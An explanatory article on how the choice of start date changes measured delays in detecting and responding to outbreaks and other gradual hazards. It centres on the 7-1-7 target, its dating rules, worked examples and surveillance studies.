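# When to start the clock: measuring response delays for hazards with no clear onset

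## What a response clock measures and why its start matters

A timeliness metric measures the time between two dated steps in handling a danger. If a health ministry learned of an outbreak on 10 May and had a team in the field on 14 May, its response took four days. The same calculation works for sepsis on a hospital ward, a famine, a recession, or the appearance of a dangerous ability in an AI system. Time zero is the date when the count starts.

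The response date is usually easy to find because someone signed an order or sent a team, which left a record. Time zero is harder to establish because many hazards build up for weeks or years with no visible first moment. Two careful people using the same records can choose different start dates and so report different delays for the same event, even when both do the arithmetic correctly.

### Milestones and intervals

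People who measure outbreak response mark four milestones. Emergence is the start of the hazard, dated by some stated rule. Detection comes when any person or system first records the event. Notification comes when a report reaches an authority with the duty to act, and response comes when officials carry out a set list of actions. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, wrote the four dates as t0, td, tn and tr. The detection delay is td − t0, the notification delay is tn − td, and the response delay is tr − tn.

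Time zero is used only in the first of these subtractions. If officials date an emergence ten days too late, they understate the detection delay by ten days, but the other two delays don't change. The detection date is used in two of them, so moving it one day later adds a day to the detection delay, takes a day off the notification delay, and leaves the total the same.

### The 7-1-7 target

Much recent work on outbreak delays uses a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days from emergence to detection, one day from detection to notification, and seven days from notification to completing early response actions. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues at the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives proposed it in *The Lancet* in July 2021, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, a study from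 South Sudan. The one-day limit originally covered more than notification. Resolve to Save Lives' summary of the article allows one day to report an outbreak and start a response, and Frieden wrote for CNN (2021) that countries should "start to investigate and report it within one day". Later users apply the limit to the report alone.

Frieden and colleagues wanted a speed target because the existing measures of readiness were scores for capacity. In the Joint External Evaluation, assessors grade a country from 1 to 5 on dozens of indicators, such as its laboratories and its health workforce. Bochner and colleagues call such measures static. A country can score well for its laboratories and still lose a week because nobody sends the sample. Think Global Health compared countries' COVID-19 death rates with their scores on one preparedness index, and then with their universal health coverage,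 which was no better as a predictor. South Korea and Taiwan had high coverage and contained the virus, but Italy and the United Kingdom also had high coverage and struggled. This is weak evidence against the scores because death rates depend on much besides preparedness, and Think Global Health adds that the scores were never meant to predict outcomes. Governments still need another way to measure how their systems perform in an emergency.

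The numbers in the target come partly from past performance. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, with a median of eight days to detection and three to notification. Resolve to Save Lives, which hosts the Alliance's secretariat, considered those figures alongside the incubation periods of epidemic-prone diseases. It had fewer published data on response, so the seven-day response limit has less evidence behind it. The limits are a little shorter than the delays health systems were already achieving, so they are more a test of performance than an estimate of how fast an outbreak becomes unmanageable.

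Bochner and colleagues then applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, working with the officials responsible for detection and response.

| Interval | Subtraction | Limit | Median | Events within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | td − t0 | 7 days | 6 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | tn − td | 1 day | 0 days | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | last of seven actions − tn | 7 days | 8 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
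| All three | | | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The detection row depends heavily on how the officials dated emergence. The median event took six days to detect, one day under the limit. If the officials had dated every emergence two days earlier, the median would have been eight days and fewer than half of the events would have met the limit. The sample probably also leaves out the hardest cases, hazards whose start nobody could date, because Bochner and colleagues analysed only events with complete dates for emergence, detection and notification, and the countries picked events for which they had data.

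International bodies have since taken up the target, though not all in the same form. In August 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the early action review, a short exercise for the first phase of an outbreak, which the 7-1-7 Alliance says is based on the target. WHO staff had already welcomed the 7-1-7 approach that spring, describing it as complementary to WHO's existing reviews, which teams mostly hold during long outbreaks or after large ones (Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong, 2023, *7-1-7*).

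The status of 7-1-7 in WHO's Fourteenth General Programme of Work, the organisation's strategy for 2025 to 2028, is less settled than its promoters suggest. The Alliance describes 7-1-7 as a joint outcome indicator of the programme, but WHO's draft definitions (2024) use a different quantity, the average number of days between the onset of an event and the initial response. They mention timeliness targets only as a plan, in the form "7-1-1-28". The indicators were still in draft in WHO's *GPW 14 Impact Measurement* (2025), with a final list due that May. This difference matters for start dates because an average is sensitive to one badly dated event. In the five-country sample, the slowest detection took 157 days and alone adds nearly four days to the mean of all 41 events.

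The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries. Its results framework, *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2025), made 7-1-7 a core indicator. The indicator is the number and share of beneficiary countries that have applied the approach, so it can rise without any country detecting anything sooner. The Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that use of 7-1-7 grew sixfold in a year across 26 countries.

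### Hazards with a first moment and hazards without one

An explosion has a clear time zero, which a security camera can record. A break-in to a computer system usually has one too, at the minute the intruder got in. The owner may not learn of it until months later, but the server logs may have recorded the time. With abrupt hazards like these, investigators may lack evidence of when the hazard began, but they know which event they are trying to date.

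A gradual hazard is a danger that builds up over time with no single observable moment of onset. Simple descriptions of 7-1-7 tend not to distinguish these hazards from those with a clear start. In Global Health Now's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*, Amanda McClelland, a senior vice president of Resolve to Save Lives, writes of detecting an outbreak "within seven days of the first case". That works for an example in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit*, the sleeping sickness case that Ethiopia detected in March 2022, its first in 31 years. But a disease that is always present at some level has no meaningful first case, so officials must decide how large a rise above the usual number of cases counts as the start.

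The five-country results may show some of this. The median time to detection was 6 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers, 16 for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, and 38 for diseases carried by insects and ticks. Part of the gap is surely real slowness, but part may come from counting the early days of a rise, when no one could have told it from ordinary variation. The groups are small (five events in the slowest) and do not divide neatly into abrupt and gradual onsets, since Lassa fever, one of the haemorrhagic fevers, is endemic in parts of West Africa.

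In a hypothetical case, a solvent seeps into a town's well and first exceeds the natural background level in January. A resident complains about the taste in March, a laboratory confirms the contaminant in May, and the water company shuts off the supply in June. The delay is five months if the clock starts in January, three if it starts in March, and one if it starts in May, even though the town's exposure is the same in each case.

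Each possible start has a name. January is the emergence date if the rule is "the first month above background"; under a rule based on the legal limit for the solvent, the date might well be later. The March complaint is the first signal, the earliest recorded observation that later proves to have belonged to the hazard. In March it may have looked like any other complaint about taste. May is the confirmation, when the evidence, here a laboratory result, meets a stated standard of proof. Detection, as 7-1-7 uses the term, falls in March if somebody at the company wrote the complaint down. If nobody did, it falls when the first record appears, perhaps as late as May.

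The 7-1-7 target covers suspected outbreaks, so stopping the detection clock does not require laboratory confirmation. Bochner and colleagues list confirmation among the seven early response actions, which come after notification.

Suppose that in July a technician tests a bottle of well water stored since the previous November and finds the solvent in it. The emergence date moves back two months and the delay grows from five months to seven, although nobody acted more slowly than the town had thought. Changing the emergence date, usually to an earlier one, because of evidence found after detection is called backdating.

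### Learning and judging

People build these clocks either to learn where their own system was slow or to judge or compare performers. The 7-1-7 Alliance lists both performance improvement and accountability among the uses of the 7-1-7 target, and advises that it works best with "non-punitive, honest, transparent assessment".

Thailand's experience illustrates the first purpose. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff traced the late detection of diarrhoea in a camp to aid workers reporting through the wrong channels. The authorities then set up new data-sharing protocols. Across the country, officials notified 95% of events involving the most dangerous diseases on time and responded on time to 99%, but detected only 71% within seven days. They could not have seen from a single figure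 for the whole delay that the first interval needed attention.

For learning, an early start is usually better, since time may have been lost before anyone wrote anything down. A late start can also hide an improvement. If the water company buys a faster laboratory test, confirmation comes in April and the shutdown in May. The delay then falls from five months to four counted from January, and from three to two counted from the complaint, but it is still one month counted from confirmation.

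When a regulator uses the delay to judge a company, the start date also has to be fair. January is a fair start if the company had a duty to test the well every month. But if it had no duty to test until someone complained, counting from January blames it for two months in which it had no reason to act. The regulator also can't simply pick the best-documented date, because a company that knows its clock starts at confirmation has a reason to send the sample off late.

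The same result can be judged differently under the two purposes. McClelland cites Uganda's 2025 Ebola outbreak, which health authorities detected in 10 days and began responding to in one day, as evidence of progress after slower responses in earlier years. It may well be, but it would still count as a miss in a table of who met the seven-day limit for detection.

Comparisons also require everyone to date the start in the same way. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* lets visitors filter results by event type and WHO region. Half of Thailand's 1,435 events met the full target, against 27% in the earlier five-country study, but the two sets of events were chosen differently. The Thai team assessed every event that met the national criteria for a health threat, while the five countries chose serious events to represent their main risks. The Thai median for detection was also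 zero days, so emergence and detection fell on the same day in at least half of the events with both dates. Surveillance may have been very quick, or staff with no better evidence may have used the date of the first record as the date of emergence. The median alone is not enough to tell which. Thai officials told the researchers that they lacked standardised data sources and guidelines for particular diseases, so it seems unlikely that the 13 health regions dated emergence in the same way.

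## Setting an emergence date: the rules used for outbreaks

Under 7-1-7, officials set the emergence date using a written rule that depends on the kind of hazard. Bochner and colleagues used three rules in the five-country study, and health authorities in Thailand and Liberia have since adopted them. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* lists each rule, with examples, for staff who record the dates.

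### Three kinds of hazard, three rules

An endemic disease is always present in an area at some level, so it has no meaningful first case. Its emergence date is instead the day when "a predetermined increase in case incidence over baseline rates occurred". Officials have to set the size of the increase in advance. Otherwise, after an outbreak, they could choose a threshold that made their detection look quick.

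Many countries have two thresholds for the same disease. Under Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response, the strategy that WHO developed for its African Region, an alert threshold calls for an investigation and an action threshold calls for control measures. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *FAQ* advises using the first threshold that should trigger an investigation or response, which will usually be the alert threshold. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Liberia one suspected case of Lassa fever is enough for an alert, but action requires a confirmed case. Counting from the alert threshold is stricter than counting from the action threshold, but it is fair to the people whose delay is being measured, because their instructions were to investigate from that day.

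For a non-endemic disease, the clock starts when the index case (the first patient investigators identify) or the first case linked to it first had symptoms. A single case of Ebola is abnormal almost anywhere, so officials have no reason to wait for cases to rise above a baseline. The infection came earlier, but patients rarely know when they caught a disease and can usually remember when they began to feel ill. For an outbreak in birds, the Alliance uses the earliest known symptoms in a bird, or the earliest known death if nobody recorded symptoms.

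This first-symptom rule counts the days a patient spends ill at home, before any health worker could have noticed anything. Those days can be a large part of the delay. In Thailand, Watakulsin and colleagues counted 597 recorded obstacles to detection, 227 of which were patients seeking care late. It is debatable whether a health ministry should answer for that time, but the ministry does have some influence over it, for example by telling people which symptoms need a doctor.

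Some threats, such as a chemical spill or a contaminated food, have neither a baseline nor an index case in the usual sense. Their emergence date is the day they first met the country's criteria for a reportable event. These criteria are a natural starting point because they are often the only written rule that separates an ordinary mishap from a public health event. But they also tie the date to national law, so two countries with different criteria can date the same spill differently.

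The Alliance's example does not fit this last rule. For a contaminated food product, its guide gives the emergence date as the earliest onset of symptoms among people exposed to the product, which is closer to the rule for non-endemic diseases. Suppose a country requires a report once three people who ate the same product have fallen ill. The first falls ill on 1 June and the third on 6 June, and a clinic records the cluster on 9 June. The delay is three days under the written rule, which is within the seven-day limit, but eight days if officials follow the example.

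Officials also have to decide which kind of hazard they face, and this can matter more than any detail of the rules. Suppose a patient in Liberia falls ill on 1 March and a clinician records a suspected case of Lassa fever on 9 March. If officials treat Lassa fever as non-endemic, the clock starts when symptoms begin and the delay is eight days. If they treat it as endemic and use the alert threshold of one suspected case, the natural reading is that the count crossed the threshold on 9 March, when the clinician first suspected the disease. Emergence and detection then fall on the same day, so the delay is zero however long the patient had waited.

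An outbreak that spreads can have several emergence dates. The 7-1-7 Alliance asks countries to assess at least the place where the event began, and allows them to apply the target again to the first case in each new district. Delays in later districts will probably be shorter, because staff there already know what to look for. A country that assesses every district may therefore report a shorter average delay than one that assesses only the origin.

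### The malaria example

The Alliance illustrates the threshold rule with an invented malaria outbreak. Clinics in a district report their cases weekly, and a week with 50 or more suspected cases exceeds the alert threshold. The surveillance system detects the outbreak on 2 May 2022. Two days later a response team goes to the district, reviews the clinic records and finds 292 cases over the previous four weeks, with weekly counts of 25, 37, 78 and 152.

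The count first reached 50 in the week of 17 to 23 April. The Alliance takes the last day of that week as the emergence date. The detection delay is therefore 9 days, from 23 April to 2 May, and the district misses the limit by two days.

Other reasonable rules give quite different delays for the same 292 cases. The first row of the table below is the Alliance's result, and the other rows are new calculations from its case counts.

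| Rule | Emergence date | Detection delay | Within 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases a week, last day of the week | 23 April | 9 days | No |
| 100 cases a week, last day of the week | 30 April | 2 days | Yes |
| 30 cases a week, last day of the week | 16 April | 16 days | No |
| 50 cases a week, first day of the week | 17 April | 15 days | No |
| 50 cases a week per 100,000 people, in a district of 200,000, last day of the week | 30 April | 2 days | Yes |

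A district that doubled its threshold from 50 to 100 cases would go from failing to passing without acting any faster. Smaller changes often make no difference, because the data are weekly and the date can only move in steps of seven days. Any threshold from 38 to 78 cases gives an emergence date of 23 April, and any threshold from 79 to 152 gives 30 April, so raising the threshold from 78 to 79 is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

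The last row of the table uses a rate, as the Alliance does in another example with a threshold of 50 cases per 100,000 people. In a district of 200,000, the 78 cases in the third week come to 39 per 100,000, which is below the threshold. A fixed count starts the clock earlier in large districts, where 50 cases may be normal. A rate corrects for population but not for how much malaria each district normally has.

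Using the last day of the week instead of the first shortens the measured delay by six days, nearly all of the seven-day allowance. The Alliance uses the last day because staff analyse the data weekly and have no total to compare with the threshold until the week ends. That is a good reason if the aim is to judge the staff, but it understates how long the outbreak ran unnoticed, because it leaves out time when people were already falling ill in unusual numbers. If the clinics had reported daily, and the 78 cases had come at an even rate, the fiftieth would have appeared on 21 April and the delay would have been 11 days. A district that moves from weekly to daily reporting can therefore get an earlier emergence date, and it will look slower unless it also detects outbreaks sooner, as daily reporting should normally allow.

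Many of the 292 cases had never reached the surveillance system, and the response team found them only by going through clinic records. If the system had received half of each week's cases, the count available to officials would not have passed 50 until the week ending 30 April, and the delay would be two days. Nine days is the more useful figure for a district that wants to improve, because it includes the clinics' failure to report, but it is harsh as a judgement on the analysts who watched the weekly totals.

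### Older rules and missing dates

Researchers were measuring outbreak delays well before 7-1-7, mostly by collecting dates from published reports. In a 2010 study, Chan and colleagues dated the start of an outbreak to the earliest symptom onset, hospitalisation or medical visit. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) applied the same rule in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* to 347 outbreaks from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, and found a median of 20 days from start to discovery.

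This rule is practical because a report that omits when the first patient fell ill may still include the date the patient came to hospital. However, a visit usually comes some days after the symptoms start. A hospitalisation or medical visit could also mark the discovery of an outbreak, so when a report gave no date for symptoms, the same visit could count as both start and discovery, making the delay zero.

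Kluberg and colleagues acknowledge that many start and discovery dates were missing and that their estimates were not entirely accurate. They think the estimates overstated the delays by a similar amount in every period, so the discovery delay would still show a downward trend of about 5.5% a year. That may be right, but they also searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed for missing dates, which Chan and colleagues had not done. If they did this only for the newer outbreaks, the error may differ between older and newer ones, and it is hard to say in which direction.

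Both teams left out endemic, seasonal and ongoing diseases, and so avoided the hardest dating problem, which is deciding when a rise above the usual level began.

Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020) did include such diseases in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, the study of 296 outbreaks that the Alliance cites in support of its limits. They started the clock for every outbreak at the onset of symptoms in the first case that investigators found. The median detection delay of eight days comes from only the 184 outbreaks that had the necessary dates.

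Setting the emergence date at first symptoms for every disease builds a delay into the figures for some of them. Impouma and colleagues point out that one confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, while most vaccine-preventable diseases need several cases over a period to reach the epidemic threshold. Suppose a country declares a measles outbreak at three confirmed cases, and the patients fall ill ten days apart. Counting from the first patient, at least 20 days pass before the count can reach the threshold. Under the threshold rule, those 20 days come before emergence, so they aren't counted as delay. This may partly explain why the median detection delay in the African Region was 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases and two days for food- and waterborne ones. Cholera accounted for 55 of the 74 food- and waterborne outbreaks in the study.

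Ratnayake, Finger and colleagues (2020), in *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*, studied 76 cholera outbreaks from 2008 to 2019. For 51 of them, no report gave the date when the first patient fell ill. The median gap between symptoms and arrival at a clinic was five days in the outbreaks with known dates, so the researchers set the missing onset dates five days before arrival.

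They then reported a median of five days from symptoms to arrival, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the values) of five to five. Because 51 of the 76 values had been filled in as five, the median had to be five whatever the other 25 were. The range is narrow because of these filled-in values, and patients' real behaviour surely varied more. One table in the same paper describes a different method, which sets the start as the day before arrival and would have given a median of one day.

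Ratnayake and colleagues also report delays that depend much less on the invented dates. The median delay to the first control measures was six days from the patient's arrival, compared with ten days from the onset of symptoms.

Some of their outbreaks probably began earlier than the recorded start. In Chad in 2017, investigators found 50 cases and 13 deaths after a recorded delay of six days. The researchers simulated 10,000 outbreaks that began with three cases, and none had more than 40 cases after seven days. The six days may be correct, since a shared contaminated well could infect 50 people at once, but it is at least as likely that there was an earlier first case nobody found.

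### What the rules yield

*An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* (Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues, 2025) adds a set of Ugandan outbreaks that involved more than one of the human, animal, plant and environmental sectors. The table lists its result with the others.

| Study | Events | Start of the clock | Median days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
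| Kluberg and colleagues | 342 outbreaks worldwide, 1996–2014 | Earliest of symptoms, hospitalisation or medical visit | 20 |
| Impouma and colleagues | 184 of 296 outbreaks in the African Region, 2017–2019 | Symptoms of the first case found | 8 |
| Ratnayake and colleagues | 76 cholera outbreaks, 2008–2019 | Symptoms of the first case, filled in for 51 | 5 |
| Bochner and colleagues | 41 events in five countries, 2018–2022 | 7-1-7 rules | 6 |
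| Fieldhouse and colleagues | 81 outbreaks in Uganda, 2018–2022, some without both dates | Earliest start date in the reports | 3 |
| Jetoh and colleagues | 134 events in Liberia, 2024–2025 | 7-1-7 rules | 6 |
| Watakulsin and colleagues | 1,299 of 1,435 events in Thailand, 2024–2025 | 7-1-7 rules | 0 |

The ranges around the medians are wide, from 0 to 157 days in the five countries. Results also differ by type of disease, and the pattern varies between studies. The next table gives median days to detection, with the number of events in brackets.

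| Disease group | Five countries | African Region | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food- and waterborne | 1 (5) | 2 (47) | 0 (143) |
| Vaccine-preventable | 16 (10) | 28 (49) | 0 (163) |
| Vector-borne | 38 (5) | 7 (24) | 0 (181) |
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 6 (11) | 9 (41) | Not separate |
| Respiratory | 4 (6) | Not separate | 0 (311) |

In the five countries, four of the five food- and waterborne events met the detection limit, compared with one of the five vector-borne events. With groups this small, a single outbreak can change a median by weeks.

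### How much of the difference is dating

The start rule can't explain every gap in these tables. Kluberg and colleagues found a median delay of 27 days for outbreaks in Africa, and Impouma and colleagues found eight. Both mostly counted from the first patient's symptoms. Impouma and colleagues also stopped the clock later, when national authorities heard of the outbreak, which should have made their delays longer. Real improvement probably accounts for much of the gap. If delays had kept falling by 5.5% a year over the 13 years between the midpoints of the two periods, 27 days would have become about 13. The choice of outbreaks matters too, since Kluberg and colleagues included only those that WHO had announced publicly and left out foodborne ones, which officials tend to detect quickly.

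For endemic diseases, the choice of rule can greatly change the measured delay. In the malaria example, the delay for one outbreak ranged from 2 to 16 days depending on the threshold. Most of the medians in the first table differ by less than that 14-day range.

The Thai median of zero is the hardest to interpret. Two thirds of the Thai events were single cases. If staff dated such a case from the day it became reportable, its delay would be zero almost by definition, as with the Lassa fever patient above. Interviews with Thai staff give this explanation some support. One officer asked whether to enter the hospital visit or the onset of symptoms as the detection date. Entering the onset would have given a delay of zero. Another said the manual did not make clear which events counted as endemic, and so which rule to use. Staff also doubted that the target suited diseases with a long onset,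 such as leprosy.

Some evidence points the other way. Thai staff often blamed late detection on patients who delayed seeking care. That delay counts toward detection time only if the clock starts at or near the first symptoms, so many events must have been dated that way. Eight consultants also checked the data for every event in the study. Watakulsin and colleagues interviewed only 13 people, who could describe the confusion but not how often it led to a wrong date.

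One pattern in the Thai results suggests that the rule matters. Thai law requires staff to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours, and clinicians presumably watch for them closely. Yet the median detection delay was five days for dangerous and emerging diseases and zero for ordinary respiratory infections. Most dangerous diseases are not endemic in Thailand, so their clocks should start with the first symptoms, while the clocks for some other diseases may have started later. Slow diagnosis of drug-resistant tuberculosis, which belongs to the dangerous group, could also explain part of the gap.

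Fieldhouse and colleagues found a similar pattern in Uganda. After adjusting for the year and past experience with the disease, outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever moved from start to detection at less than half the rate of other outbreaks. After detection, they moved to a confirmed diagnosis almost three times as fast. The slower detection may be entirely because early haemorrhagic fever is easy to mistake for malaria. But investigators may also trace the first patient more thoroughly for Ebola than for anthrax, and a more thorough search tends to produce an earlier start date.

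Of the 129 outbreaks that met the Ugandan team's criteria, only 82 had complete documentation. For each milestone, the team used the earliest date in any report, or the government's date where reports conflicted. In its statistical analysis of the time from start to detection, it replaced missing detection dates with the date of the next known milestone. The analysis still included only 55 outbreaks, presumably because most of the others had no start date.

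Missing dates probably aren't random. Ratnayake and colleagues found few reports from countries with continuous cholera transmission, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and thought this was likely because start dates are hard to establish there. In the African Region, the share of outbreaks with a usable detection delay fell from 73% in 2017 to 54% in 2019, while the median delay fell from 14 days to 4. Impouma and colleagues checked that the outbreaks they kept resembled the full set in features such as region and income, but the outbreaks without dates could still have been the slower ones. If they were, some of the fall in the median delay is due to missing data.

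Dating the same events under two rules would help separate the effect of the dating rule from the speed of surveillance. The Thai ministry is well placed to try this, with nearly 1,300 dated events in one database. Staff could recalculate the median delay by dating every event from the first patient's symptoms, where the records give them. If the median stayed close to zero, Thailand's surveillance would be about as fast as the published figure suggests.

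## Choosing between the first signal and confirmation

Investigators usually need evidence collected after the event to date a hazard's emergence, and for some hazards they never find enough. People can still measure a delay from the first signal or the confirmation, since those dates are already on record. They may also prefer these starting points when judging what an organisation did with the information it had.

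Suppose herders in two districts report unusual cattle deaths on 1 May, and the cause in both is anthrax. In the northern district, a laboratory confirms anthrax on 6 May and vets start vaccinating on 12 May. In the southern district, confirmation comes on 21 May and vaccination starts on 24 May. Measured from the herders' reports, the response took 11 days in the north and 23 in the south. Measured from confirmation, it took six days in the north and three in the south. The southern herds waited 12 days longer for vaccine, but measuring from confirmation makes the southern response look twice as fast because it leaves out the 20 days spent waiting for a result.

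A first-signal clock includes those 20 days, so it is better for finding time lost while people doubted the evidence. It gives officials a reason to check weak reports quickly, but also a reason not to write them down, since an unrecorded report can't start the clock. Confirmation is much easier to date, because few people will dispute the date on a laboratory result or an official declaration. Hospital staff treating sepsis can similarly count from the first abnormal reading or from when the patient meets the full criteria.

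### Suspected and confirmed cases in 7-1-7

The 7-1-7 target counts from emergence, but officials using it still have to choose between suspicion and confirmation when they set the detection date. The 7-1-7 Alliance's reference guide puts detection close to the first signal. A clinician's suspicion is enough if somebody records it in a log book, a patient's chart or a request for a laboratory test. The Alliance's FAQ keeps the date of that record even if the patient turns out to have a different reportable disease from the one suspected.

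Laboratory confirmation is normally an early response action, but some countries require reports only of confirmed cases. In those countries, according to the FAQ, the detection date will usually be the day the laboratory records a positive result. If a clinic sends off a sample without telling a health authority, the notification date under the reference guide is the day the authority receives the result.

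Under these rules, the wait for one slow test can fall in any of the three intervals. Suppose a patient falls ill with a non-endemic disease on 1 March. A clinician suspects the disease and sends a sample on 4 March. The laboratory gets a positive result on 14 March and tells the health authority that day. Officials finish the last response action on 16 March.

| Reporting rule and what the clinic does | Detection | Notification | Response | Limit missed |
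|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cases reportable, clinic phones the authority on 4 March | 3 days | 0 days | 12 days | Response |
| Suspected cases reportable, clinic only sends the sample | 3 days | 10 days | 2 days | Notification |
| Only confirmed cases reportable | 13 days | 0 days | 2 days | Detection |

The total is 15 days in every row. A ministry that looked only at which limit was missed would try to fix its response teams in the first row, its clinics' reporting in the second and its surveillance in the third, although the test took ten days in all of them. Some rows are worse for the public than others, because a phone call on 4 March gives officials ten extra days to isolate the patient and trace contacts. The response figure doesn't reflect that benefit, because it runs until the last applicable action is complete.

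Officials in South Sudan treat a single confirmed case of a non-endemic disease as an outbreak, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Six outbreaks there had recorded reasons for slow detection, including late collection of specimens in two and slow transport of specimens in one. If a written suspicion had counted as detection, slow transport could not have delayed it, so at least one detection date probably waited for the laboratory. This evidence is thin, but a comparison between countries should at least state which of them count suspected cases.

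### When a record counts as a detection

Computers now make many of the first records that count as detection, before any person looks at them. The 7-1-7 Alliance gives two rulings on such cases, and they support different conclusions.

In one example, a media-scanning system logs a news article on 4 January 2023, and an analyst identifies it as a signal and records it in a logbook on 6 January. The detection date is 6 January. In the other, a surveillance database holds figures showing that a district passed its alert threshold on 4 February, and an analyst notices on 6 February. The detection date is 4 February, and the Alliance treats the analyst's delay as a bottleneck for notification.

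Suppose each outbreak emerged five days before the computer recorded it, and each analyst told the responsible authority the day they noticed it.

| | Detection | Notification | Total | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 7 days | 0 days | 7 days | Both |
| Threshold crossing | 5 days | 2 days | 7 days | Detection only |

Both analysts left a record unread for two days. In the media programme, those days count towards detection and fit within its seven-day limit. In the database programme, they count towards notification and exceed its one-day limit, so the programme fails.

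There is a reasonable case for treating threshold crossings and news articles differently. A threshold crossing already meets a rule that officials set in advance, so the analyst only has to notice it, but an article doesn't count as a signal until somebody judges that it describes a possible outbreak. If every logged article counted, a system could "detect" nearly everything immediately by copying all of the day's news. But the 7-1-7 Alliance's definition doesn't make this distinction, and its reference guide is ambiguous about it. The guide lists detection by a media-scanning system among its examples of a first record, then uses the analyst's date in its worked example.

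In that worked example, a measles outbreak runs for three weeks while nobody adds up the cases. The clinics presumably had records of sick children, but these don't count as detection, which comes when an analyst records a newspaper story about the deaths. If the district had software that totalled the cases and compared them with a threshold, the detection date could be weeks earlier even if nobody read the output. Installing the software would then shorten the district's measured detection delay and lengthen its notification delay, even if no official learned of the outbreak any sooner.

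When the aim is to learn, the simplest remedy is to keep both the date the system recorded the event and the date a person noticed it. The gap between them shows whether the programme needs more sources of information or more people to read the ones it has.

### Signals that only hindsight can identify

The main objection to starting the clock at the first signal is that officials can identify that signal only once they know the hazard was real.

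South Sudan's early warning system logged 414,057 alerts, or about 570 a day, between August 2023, when the country adopted 7-1-7, and July 2025. Officials verified 7% of them, roughly 29,000, and nine events proved to be outbreaks, about one for every 46,000 alerts.

This ratio makes outbreaks look harder to spot than they are, because one outbreak can produce many alerts and an alert can concern a real event that is not an outbreak, such as a chemical accident. But even if each of the nine outbreaks had produced 1,000 alerts, only about one alert in 46 would have concerned an outbreak. A reviewer who knows the nine outbreaks can trace each one back to its earliest alert, but the officer on duty had to start with that day's 570 alerts, and the one about an outbreak may have looked like all the others.

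A delay counted from the first alert can include time when no reasonable officer would have acted. It also leaves out the resources needed to investigate every similar alert. A country that sent a team to each one would have short first-signal delays at first, but would eventually run out of staff and vehicles.

Better recording strengthens the objection to starting the clock at the first signal. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* also reports that the system logged over a million alerts from January 2013 to July 2023. Officials verified 27% of them, and 25 events proved to be outbreaks. The monthly number of alerts has since roughly doubled, from about 8,000 to 17,000. With more alerts on file, a reviewer is more likely to find an early one that fits the outbreak, so the measured delay can grow even if officials act just as quickly.

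One option is to start the clock at the first alert that the officer's instructions said to investigate, as 7-1-7 does with alert thresholds for endemic diseases. This works only if the instructions are realistic. If officials were required to check all 414,057 alerts, the 7% verification rate suggests that the requirement far exceeded their capacity.

### Reference dates for media-based surveillance

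Media scanning is a form of event-based surveillance, which looks for outbreaks in news reports, social media and other informal sources. Traditional, indicator-based surveillance uses regular case counts from clinics and laboratories. To judge whether media-based systems give useful early warning, researchers must compare the systems' alerts with a reference date, and the result depends heavily on the date they choose.

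Media scanning looks slow when timed from the start of an outbreak, but mostly early when compared with the official report. *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing measure for each comparison. Intrinsic timeliness is the time from the start of an outbreak to the alert, and extrinsic timeliness is the time from the alert to the official report. In earlier studies of intrinsic timeliness, alerts came between 19 days and three months after the first case that investigators later identified. In studies of extrinsic timeliness, alerts ranged from one day after the official report to 20 days before it.

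Extrinsic timeliness, like any measure tied to confirmation, depends partly on how quickly officials confirm the event. If a health ministry takes five days longer to publish its report, the media system's apparent lead grows by five days even though it detected nothing sooner. Very early alerts are also hard to interpret, since an article that appeared long before the official report may have been about something else.

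Some researchers have dealt with this by setting a window around the start of the outbreak. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, tested two media-based systems on seasonal influenza in 24 countries. They dated the start of each outbreak from a rise in laboratory-confirmed cases and counted an alert as timely if it came within two weeks before or after that date. The systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks, but only 22 within the window.

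Ganser and colleagues set the limit at two weeks afterwards because official influenza data usually lag by more than that, so an alert within the window could still be ahead of the official figures. They allowed no more than two weeks beforehand because they thought earlier alerts would probably be false. Both reasons are sensible, but the result is sensitive to the choice of window. A wider one could have raised the share of timely detections from 9% towards 74%. An alert three weeks early also counts the same as one three weeks late. The 9% may be low partly because the test used only the number of reports each week, whereas a human analyst would read them.

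Shen and colleagues call a fixed window arbitrary because it ignores differences between countries. They propose an "early detection interval" for each country, and calculated these intervals for the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. The interval starts at the earliest genetic evidence that Omicron was in the country. This is either a published estimate, worked backwards from the family tree of virus samples, or the collection date of the first Omicron sample in two public databases. The interval ends when statistical methods find an upturn in weekly case counts. An alert inside the interval comes after the variant arrived but before routine surveillance could have shown it.

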